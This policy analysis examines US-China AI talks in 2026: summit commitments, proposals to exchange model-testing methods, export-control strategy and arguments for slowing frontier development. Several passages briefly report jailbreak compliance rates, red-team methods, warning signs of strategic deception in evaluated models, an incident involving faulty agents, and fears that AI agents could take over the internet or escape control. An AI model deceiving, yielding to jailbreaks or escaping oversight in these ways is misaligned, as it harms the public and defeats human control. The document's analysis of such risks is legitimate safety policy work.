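The exchange on testing would be the first official US-China work aimed directly at the evaluation gap, but so far it is an American expectation. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report of the speech, gives the aims as guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings, and does not mention testing. It also describes the two countries as still establishing the dialogue, seven weeks after the White House described it as established.

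A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip that China could buy under license. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was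 trying to build its own chips.

The United States still maintained that chip controls were not up for negotiation in the AI talks, and China went ahead with the meeting anyway. This is a modest sign that the two subjects can be kept apart. It doesn't show that China has stopped linking them, because China had other reasons to go ahead, including the tariff talks and its role as summit host.

#### Human involvement in military decisions

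The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI, but his description of the agreement varied. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched unless a human was involved.

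These are very different commitments. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, or a defensive gun that fires at an incoming missile faster than a person could react. The last might cover only the decision to begin an operation, and would allow machines to choose targets after that. Even if both presidents agreed to something, Bessent's account doesn't show which version.

The Chinese readout, published by Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), doesn't mention the agreement or military decisions. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This phrase is consistent with Bessent's account but only weakly supports it, because Xi had said nearly the same thing in Washington two months earlier, before any such agreement.

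The two leaders may well have discussed the subject. China may have left it out because the conversation was informal or officials had not settled the wording. Still, the White House announced the narrower Lima statement of 2024 in writing, while Bessent described this understanding in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

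#### The "minimum guardrails"

Some reports went further and announced an agreement on guardrails. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, relies on an interview Trump gave to NBC. In the quoted remarks, Trump said that he and Xi were both strongly interested in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". These remarks describe a shared opinion rather than the agreement reported in the headline.

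Even Trump's exact words are uncertain. BigGo Finance quotes him as saying that China has "limitless demand" for American farm goods, while *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) has "insatiable appetite". Other quotations differ in the same way, which suggests that BigGo Finance's were translated into another language and back. The Chinese readout reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy, but doesn't mention guardrails. On the same day, according to BigGo Finance, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

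### What is still due

In the September documents, the two governments promised another exchange on AI in November. The Korea Times took this to mean the meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, while the Associated Press described it as a separate dialogue on AI. If the presidents' conversation counts, the governments kept the promise, but the conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for testing methods. No separate session between officials has been publicly confirmed.

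Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting near Miami. The reported agenda is about trade. The two sides have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Neither government has announced a plan to sign anything on AI at the summit.

### The commitments so far

| Date | Commitment | Source | Confirmed by both? | Carried out by early December 2026? |
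|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Hold government talks on AI | Woodside summit | Yes | Yes, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| November 2024 | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | White House, quoted by Geopolitechs | The White House announced it as a joint position | Unknown; no method of checking |
| May 2026 | Hold a new government dialogue on AI | Xinhua | Yes; the US did so formally in September | Begun in New York on September 20 |
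| September 2026 | Hold another exchange in November | The White House; Xinhua | Yes | The presidents discussed AI; no separate session confirmed |
| September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | The White House; Xinhua | Yes | No public sign that it is working |
| September 2026 | Use the term "super intelligence" | The Korea Times, citing the White House | No; China "respects" the term | By the US only |
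| November 2026 | Exchange best practices on testing models | Bessent, in The Straits Times | No | No public sign of it |
| November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in AsiaOne | No | Unknown; neither side has explained how it would work |
| November 2026 | Have "minimum guardrails" | Trump, in BigGo Finance | No | No; the term is undefined |

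## The case for a narrow exchange between technical experts

The exchange on model testing that Bessent described in November resembles what several American researchers had proposed since the spring. They want specialists from the two countries to meet regularly and compare how they look for extreme risks in AI models, without either side giving anything up. In May, Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested starting with testing methods. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposed a standing exchange of best practice with no bargaining. Singer's colleague Sheehan (2026) named the approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

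### From shared danger to parallel action

People anywhere can misuse a model, wherever its developer is based. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites US government research which found that DeepSeek's open-weight model R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. These figures come from a rival government and describe models that are now old. They also measure only how often models comply, and a weak model that never refuses may help an attacker less than a more capable one that complies only sometimes. Still, they show why the US government has a stake in how Chinese developers test their models.

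Americans could also suffer from an attack on China. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars who warn that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing could have global effects like those of the Covid pandemic.

The next premise is that neither country is good at testing yet. Sheehan writes that safety research has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China, but the next advance could come from either. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures in a column carried by Jewish World Review. The increase shows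 interest in the subject, but not that any company has delayed a release because of a test. China has more experience with regulation, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from its system for registering and testing models without adopting its censorship.

If both premises hold, a better test in one country protects people in the other, as long as developers act on the results. A Chinese developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can add safeguards or keep the weights private, which makes Americans safer too. Knight and Singer offer gene editing as an encouraging precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. The case shows that China can bring its rules closer to foreign standards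 when it sees a reason to, but it acted after a public scandal, which is a stronger push than a meeting of experts.

Sheehan's approach requires less trust than an arms-control deal. In such a deal, each country limits itself because the other does, so each needs to know that the other is complying. Under Sheehan's approach, each country adopts a safety measure because it benefits even if the other country doesn't adopt it. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accept that neither country is ready to slow down.

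A hypothetical example shows which measures parallel action can deliver. Suppose a new test costs a country 3 units and prevents harm worth 5 at home and 4 in the other country. The country gains 2 by adopting it, whatever its rival does. Now suppose a different measure prevents the same harm but costs 7, perhaps because it delays a valuable model. A country that adopts it alone loses 2, so neither will do so. If both adopt it, each receives 9 in benefits and gains 2 overall, but a country that cheats while the other complies gains 4. The second measure therefore needs an agreement and a way to detect cheating, and parallel action can't provide either.

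### What each side would learn about the other

Sheehan expects talks to help even when they don't improve anyone's tests. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume that it takes none, which gives them a reason to cut their own. Experts who spend days discussing a risk can often tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about it. The talks aim to build confidence that the other side understands the risks, since neither government is likely to trust the other's intentions. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee acting on it. A well-informed scientist in either country may have no influence over what companies there release.

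*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu argued that talking to China gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures, and that a country that shuts itself out can't understand or exploit its rival's vulnerabilities.

This argument may win over officials who care little for cooperation, but it could also spoil the exchange. Chinese experts who think the Americans have come to find weaknesses will say as little as possible. The Chinese experts can collect information too, and the Americans probably have more to lose because their models are ahead.

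### What would be on the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with a short list of risks that specialists can treat as technical problems. They name cyberattacks, AI errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, suggests using the categories in the international report by Bengio and colleagues.

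In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, published a poll of seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. They scored 12 topics from 1 to 5, both for value and for the chance that governments could make progress on them. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials were much more pessimistic about its prospects. The officials gave only two topics a better than even chance, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software.

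The topics that ranked highest on value and feasibility combined were AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Kimmel recommends a working group on one or two of these, starting with simple exchanges of information. Kimmel polled only 13 people, most of them found through professional contacts, so small differences between topics mean little. The gap between the two groups is more informative, because the people with the most experience of official talks expected the least from them.

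Asia Society also thinks weapons of mass destruction are the most promising place to start, since neither government wants others to gain such abilities. It thinks cyber risks are harder to discuss because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. The views of Kimmel's former officials suggest a way to divide the subject. They were fairly hopeful about fixing shared software, which doesn't require either side to discuss its own attacks.

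Within each area of risk, the experts would compare methods. Knight and Singer want them to discuss red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave to expose its weaknesses. The two sides could compare how to organize these teams, when a language model can replace a human expert on one, and how to test a model working inside another application, such as a coding assistant. They would not reveal the tactics that worked. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from an American think tank, also proposes sharing lessons from carrying out developers' own practices, such as risk assessments before release and outside audits.

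Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the rule still distinguishes better ways to supervise a test from better ways to get dangerous answers out of a model.

Safeguards for open-weight models fit this agenda less easily. Knight and Singer would limit the discussion to tools outside a model, such as content filters and usage restrictions, because sharing methods that require access to its inner workings could reveal how to build a better model. But such tools don't protect an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, and developers don't yet know how to build lasting safeguards into the weights. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to work on this problem together, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper also sees a shared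 interest in it (Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*). If the experts follow Knight and Singer's limit strictly, they will have little to offer on the models that most Chinese developers release. A sensible exception would be research that both sides are willing to publish, since the other side could then read it anyway.

MacCarthy and Schonander would not use the talks to press China to give up open weights. China would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry, and Washington encourages open models at home.

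### A worked example: comparing biology tests

Knight and Singer propose comparing "wet-lab proxy studies", which are uplift trials carried out in a laboratory. These trials can use a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The following example is invented.

An American and a Chinese laboratory each need to decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help. The American laboratory recruits 80 novices and gives half of them the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Eight of the 40 with the model succeed (20%), compared with six of the 40 without it (15%). Chance could easily produce this difference in groups this small, so the laboratory concludes that the model gives no meaningful help.

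The Chinese laboratory has a stricter rule. It decides beforehand that a rise of 10 points would be meaningful, and it clears a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise is below 10. For the American results, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.20 × 0.80/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/40) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 points

The interval around the observed rise of 5 points runs from roughly −12 to +22. The true rise could be more than double what the Chinese laboratory considers meaningful, so the model fails.

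The two laboratories have reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The American trial was too small to be reassuring, because it would miss a true rise from 15% to 35% almost half the time. The Chinese rule is hard to meet in practice. If the success rates stayed the same, a model would need a trial with about 440 people in each group to pass, and Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview had at most 12 in a group. The Chinese scientists would therefore have to explain what other evidence they use, and the Americans would have to explain why they treat an inconclusive result as a good one.

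They could have this conversation without discussing any dangerous biology. Knight and Singer would withhold the methods that get a model to help and the specific knowledge that makes its help dangerous. The table applies the same principle to the rest of the study.

| Part of the study | Each laboratory reports | Each laboratory withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Task | That it is harmless, and how experts judged it a fair substitute | The dangerous procedure it stands in for |
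| Participants | Their number and training, the time allowed, and the comparison group's tools | Their identities |
| Elicitation | Hours of work, computing budget, and whether safeguards were off | The prompts, tools and training methods that worked |
| Marking | Who marks the work, and whether they know who used the model | The marking scheme, which lists the steps that matter |
| Laboratory safety | Rules for supervision and for handling materials | Details of the site's own security |
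| Verdict | The smallest rise that counts as meaningful, and the rule for clearing a model | Results for unreleased models |

The two laboratories could compare their decision rules on real data by testing the same open-weight model, which would reveal nothing about either side's secret systems. Each would still have to trust the other's description of its usual practice. But a laboratory can check for itself whether a decision rule works better, so it can benefit from a good one even if its counterpart never uses it.

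### Who would attend

After the mismatch in Geneva, all these authors want technical specialists to take part in the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would pair them with officials senior enough to act on what they hear. They mention a rumor that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, and say Washington should then send someone of equal rank along with its experts. Bessent and He Lifeng ended up leading the September talks, so the officials are senior enough, but neither government has named a technical team.

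The Commerce Department's testing center is the obvious choice for the American side. Asia Society would add the Energy Department and its nuclear security agency, which have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. It thinks the National Security Agency is a poor fit for the early meetings because it is an intelligence agency. Singer wants the government to prepare with AI developers, who know best which details would reveal trade secrets, but to stay alert to the companies' own interests.

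On the Chinese side, Knight and Singer suggest inviting researchers from Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, who combine technical knowledge with access to officials. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has evaluation skills, but its place on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, is an obstacle. Kimmel would seek wider outside advice by having Washington ask for public comments before the talks, as it did for a new US-China trade board.

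*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, offers the most developed design for a permanent body. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Its work would include agreeing on definitions, exchanging routine information and reviewing incidents afterward. Godek and Elmgren model it on the two militaries' regular meetings on safety at sea, which they cite as evidence that a dialogue can last if it is regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

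Kimmel points out that China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The climate talks were suspended even though climate change, like AI, was a shared danger with plenty of technical work to do. Knight and Singer want AI talks "divorced from the ups and downs" of the relationship, but either government can suspend them whenever it wants to show displeasure.

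### Why chips and access to models are left out

Sheehan's objection to trading chips for safety follows from the idea of parallel action. Making AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that treats safety as a concession will do the minimum. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the United States should not use the talks as another way to limit the capabilities of Chinese models.

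Access to American models is harder to exclude because it bears directly on safety. Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess a system they can't use, and Chinese banks and hospitals need to find flaws in their software as much as American ones do. But Project Glasswing included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese defenders, but they leave it out because it is now "politically radioactive" in Washington, a phrase they take from Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology.

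Triolo doubts that safety talks can be kept separate from competition. According to Domino Theory, he criticized an Anthropic policy memo for not explaining how deeper safety talks could continue under "sharper competitive denial". The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite new chip limits, but asking China to send its best scientists to share their methods would test its goodwill more.

### Whether the talks should lead to red lines

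People who favor talks disagree most about where the talks should lead. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the two governments discuss red lines and limits on releases only after a long period of building confidence, and don't want them to aim even for shared norms yet. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments under any circumstances. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus, and admits that parallel action "might well prove insufficient" as the technology develops.

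Triolo wants more, and sooner. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo's proposal for a "crisis management mechanism", through which the two governments would define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use by third parties. They reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next round of talks. In a July podcast, *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, Triolo called for a "minimally viable framework" for governing advanced models, followed by a neutral international body. Triolo rejects a general pause in development because nobody could agree on when to end it, but considers talks between the two governments nearly the last chance to get control of the technology.

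The invented costs and benefits above support Triolo on one point. Some worthwhile measures cost a country more than they save it at home, and sharing expertise will not persuade it to adopt them on its own. MacCarthy and Schonander's preferred model, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, doesn't solve this problem, because each government was stating a policy it already favored.

But a red line also needs a test that both sides accept. The two laboratories in the example would disagree about whether the same model had crossed a line on biological weapons, and their governments would then accuse each other of cheating or exaggerating. Triolo's plan therefore depends on much of the technical work that the narrower proposals call for. The governments could start with abilities that are easier to measure, such as completing a simulated attack on a computer network, where success is obvious.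 But the first red line would then be in cybersecurity, where each government has the most to hide.

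## The case for widening the American lead before bargaining

A red line that mattered would require both countries to give something up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chris McGuire argues that China won't do this while it thinks it can catch up with the United States. McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, and before that he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He would limit talks with China to safety while applying "maximum pressure", meaning export controls tight enough to leave China much further behind.

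### The argument step by step

McGuire accepts that the two countries share a danger and thinks they will have to cooperate on it in the long run. He is concerned with how to get an agreement that China would keep.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Both countries could suffer a catastrophe if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon | Shared interest |
| At the 2024 talks, the Americans described shared risks and the Chinese complained about chip controls | History |
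| China has refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make | History |
| Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists using AI, and sees safety talks as a way to catch up | Chinese motives |
| While China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment, it won't accept costly limits or stick to them | Prediction based on those motives |
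| Much tighter export controls would widen the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24 | Prediction |
| A China that far behind would want limits on American AI, and would keep its own promises for fear of American detection and retaliation | Prediction |

McGuire concludes that Washington should tighten the controls now, keep them out of the talks, and expect a real agreement only later.

McGuire supports this by comparing three options. The United States could loosen its controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves well. It could tighten them to gain leverage. Or it could keep its current policy until some disaster changes minds in Beijing. The first option depends on China's goodwill and the third on a disaster, so tightening controls looks prudent by comparison. McGuire doesn't discuss Sheehan's "safety in parallel". He would probably say that it doesn't belong on the list, because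 it avoids the demanding promises he wants to obtain.

McGuire wants to stop Chinese companies from buying American chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them through third countries, and using American chipmaking technology to produce their own. Nobody has yet tried the full policy. In a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, McGuire called the Trump administration's approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China "a sea change." The limits of November 2026 were only a partial version of what he wants, since Chinese companies can still buy the H200.

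### Arms control and the Cuban Missile Crisis

The historical premises are the best supported, except for the claim that China breaks its agreements. Singer gives a similar account of the 2024 talks. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In July 2024 China also suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. But McGuire gives no examples of Chinese cheating, so his evidence that China is reluctant to sign agreements is much stronger than his evidence that it breaks them.

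China did agree to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which is an obvious counterexample. McGuire calls it a sensible step but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one". Neither country wants a machine to decide on a nuclear strike, whereas limits on AI development would hold back something China badly wants.

He also thinks Chinese leaders have had no experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which changed American and Soviet leaders. The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962 brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. According to McGuire, their nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive until then. Within about nine months of the crisis, they signed the Hotline Agreement, which set up a direct link for emergencies, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

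The comparison is useful, but it only partly supports McGuire's policy. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958, so when the leaders wanted a treaty, their negotiators already knew the subject well. This is a good reason to start technical talks before a crisis, and McGuire agrees that a dialogue could help prepare for later negotiations. China also had a nuclear scare in 1969, when its leaders left Beijing during a border conflict with the Soviet Union because they feared a nuclear attack.

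The United States already had a large lead in nuclear weapons in 1962, and many historians think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put missiles in Cuba partly to offset it. The American lead may therefore have helped cause the crisis. The 1963 agreements did not cap either side's arsenal. The first caps on long-range missiles, which are most like the agreement McGuire wants, came in 1972, after a Soviet buildup had brought the two sides to rough parity.

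### What China is afraid of

The claim that Beijing mainly fears falling behind is harder to check. Chan, who testified to the House of Representatives' China committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. A factory rarely needs the world's best model, so a government with those priorities might tolerate a two-year lag. But Chan added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense, and a wide gap would worry them a great deal.

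China may also want to control AI for domestic reasons. Its leaders don't want criminals to use a model against Chinese banks, or to lose control of one themselves, and they already require developers to pass security assessments. On this view, they would adopt many safety measures regardless of the size of the American lead. McGuire doesn't address this point directly, but his focus on limits that would stop China from closing the gap suggests he would probably say that domestic motives are no longer enough once safety measures start to slow Chinese developers down. If so, he and Sheehan disagree less than they seem to. China might adopt less burdensome measures for its own sake, and the argument for pressure applies only to those that would slow its developers significantly.

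If Bessent was right in May that China was willing to talk because it was behind, the existing lead has already had an effect. But McGuire writes that China has long sought a safety dialogue, so the lead may not be the reason. Agreeing to talk is also a much smaller concession than agreeing to limits.

### Would fear lead to an agreement?

The prediction about compliance has a simple logic. Suppose cheating on an agreement is worth G to China, the chance that the United States detects it is d, and the punishment costs China P. A government that cared about nothing else would comply if:

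d × P > G

McGuire expects a bigger lead to raise both the chance of detecting a violation (d) and the punishment for it (P), because better American models would help to detect violations and make retaliation more damaging. In an invented example, China's gain from cheating (G) is 10, d is 0.3 and P is 20. The expected punishment, d × P, is 6, which is less than the gain, so China cheats. If a bigger lead raises d to 0.6 and P to 30, the expected punishment rises to 18 and China complies.

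But a wider gap could also raise G, since a country that is far behind has more to gain from secretly catching up. If G rises to 20 in this example, China cheats again. McGuire doesn't consider this effect, and his case depends on it being smaller than the other two effects.

Frightened governments don't always negotiate. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent. McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as a profound risk to its security, the same perception that worries Bauschard. McGuire might reply that a narrow gap is more dangerous, because he expects China to use its own AI to threaten the United States as it catches up. That is a reason to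 prefer being ahead, but it doesn't remove the danger of an early attack.

McGuire's argument also assumes, without saying so, that the United States would still want a deal once it was far ahead. He says China would negotiate to get at least modest limits on American AI. An American government with a two-year lead would therefore have to accept limits on its own companies in return for promises from a much weaker rival. The United States could become less willing to bargain even as pressure made China more willing.

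### Talking without accepting limits

Some Americans who share McGuire's distrust of Beijing would never make that trade. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports talks and a crisis channel but opposes binding limits, partly because other countries have abandoned or secretly broken arms treaties. McGuire treats the Cold War Hotline Agreement as one of the first results of serious negotiation, while R Street values the hotline because it let rivals communicate without restricting either of them. R Street worries that finance officials, such as those now leading the talks, will accept limits to have something to announce at a summit.

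The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, takes a similar position. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) urged Trump to reject any agreement that weakened chip controls and to doubt that unverifiable guardrails would change Chinese behavior. Harding wanted to judge the September summit by whether China was keeping its earlier promises, and pointed to signs that it was falling short on the farm purchases it had agreed to in May.

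Staying ahead has broad support in Congress, and Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported that members of both parties backed it at a hearing in June. Lawmakers are more divided about talks, though not along party lines. After the Beijing summit, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them and hoped for "some kind of international agreement".

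These doubts could affect the talks because Congress can write chip controls into law. Harding noted in September that Congress was considering several bills to limit sales of high-end chips and close smuggling loopholes. Such laws would help McGuire's plan by making it harder for a president to trade chips for promises, but they would also make it harder to reward China for keeping an agreement.

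### How long the lead would take to build

Even if pressure works, it widens the lead slowly. If Chinese progress stopped completely, an 8-month lead would take 10 months to reach 18 months, and 16 months to reach 24. If China kept advancing at half the American speed, the same gains would take 20 and 32 months. At that rate, starting from May 2026, the lead would reach 18 months in January 2028 and 24 months in January 2029.

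The controls may not stay effective for much longer. Harding cites an estimate that a shortage of computing power will hold back China's AI industry for only another two or three years. If so, Washington might have the leverage McGuire wants only briefly before Chinese chips erode it.

Talks could also lapse in the meantime. China has suspended several dialogues with the United States to protest American actions, and much tighter controls would give it a reason to suspend this one. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued before the September talks that faster development and recent incidents with rogue AI made the timing critical, and that it would be foolish not to test a possible opening. McGuire might answer that his plan keeps a dialogue going throughout, so little is lost if a binding agreement comes late. The Shenzhen meeting gives him some support because it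 took place just after chip limits were announced, though those limits were much milder than the ones he proposes.

### Amodei's slowdown

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants a bigger lead, but he would use it to give developers more time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face intrusion had convinced him that a stronger group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought another year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

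He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified. According to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay that day.

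According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks it could then dominate them militarily. An eight-month lead would allow an eight-month delay. To lengthen the lead, he wants Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

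This makes Amodei an awkward ally for McGuire. They want similar controls, but McGuire's plan depends on China seeing a wide and growing gap, and a slowdown would use it up. Both plans could succeed only if the controls slowed China by more than the safety work slowed the United States. Amodei's rule also requires an accurate measure of the lead. If American companies believed they were eight months ahead but were really five, slowing by eight would put them three months behind.

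Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that any slowdown is a mistake. In Leavy's view, a country can win either by making the open-weight model that everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and the plan threatens both. The charge about open weights needs some qualification, since Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Amodei had said in July he opposed banning open-weight models.

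Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay suggest how Beijing might respond to McGuire's combination of safety talks and pressure. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while he was trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

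Anthropic's commercial interest makes its argument easier to dismiss, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The company had been calling for tighter controls for some time. Testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up.

McGuire would probably answer the charge of pretext by saying that Chinese strategists already see arms control as a way for strong countries to stay strong, so pressure adds little to their suspicion. This is plausible for military strategists, but pressure could still weaken Chinese scientists who want stricter safety rules, because their opponents at home could accuse them of helping the Americans.

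Amodei again rejected a pause in a sequel published on November 30. Lifland (2026) replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has. Lifland would reverse McGuire's order by trying hard for an international agreement first and working to slow China down only if that failed.

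## The case for agreed limits on frontier development

Lifland is one of many researchers who want the two governments to agree on limits before either tries to get ahead of the other. They think a warning channel or an exchange of testing methods would not address the main problem, which is that each country would keep building models whose abilities it can't measure, partly because the other was doing the same.

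### Why one country or company won't slow down alone

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about controlling how fast the most advanced models improve and slowing that improvement if necessary. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

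The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a count that puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, which committed them to little, since they can carry on as before until the tools exist.

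Pachocki went further in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in coding and cybersecurity.

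Winning the race would not necessarily make the winner safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races could lose, provoke a war, or build a superintelligence that nobody controls. A bigger American lead makes the United States less likely to lose, but it protects nobody from an American system that escapes control unless American developers use the lead to slow down. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, trace much of the disagreement to whether a superintelligence would obey its operators. People who want to win the race expect that it would, while people who fear extinction expect that it wouldn't.

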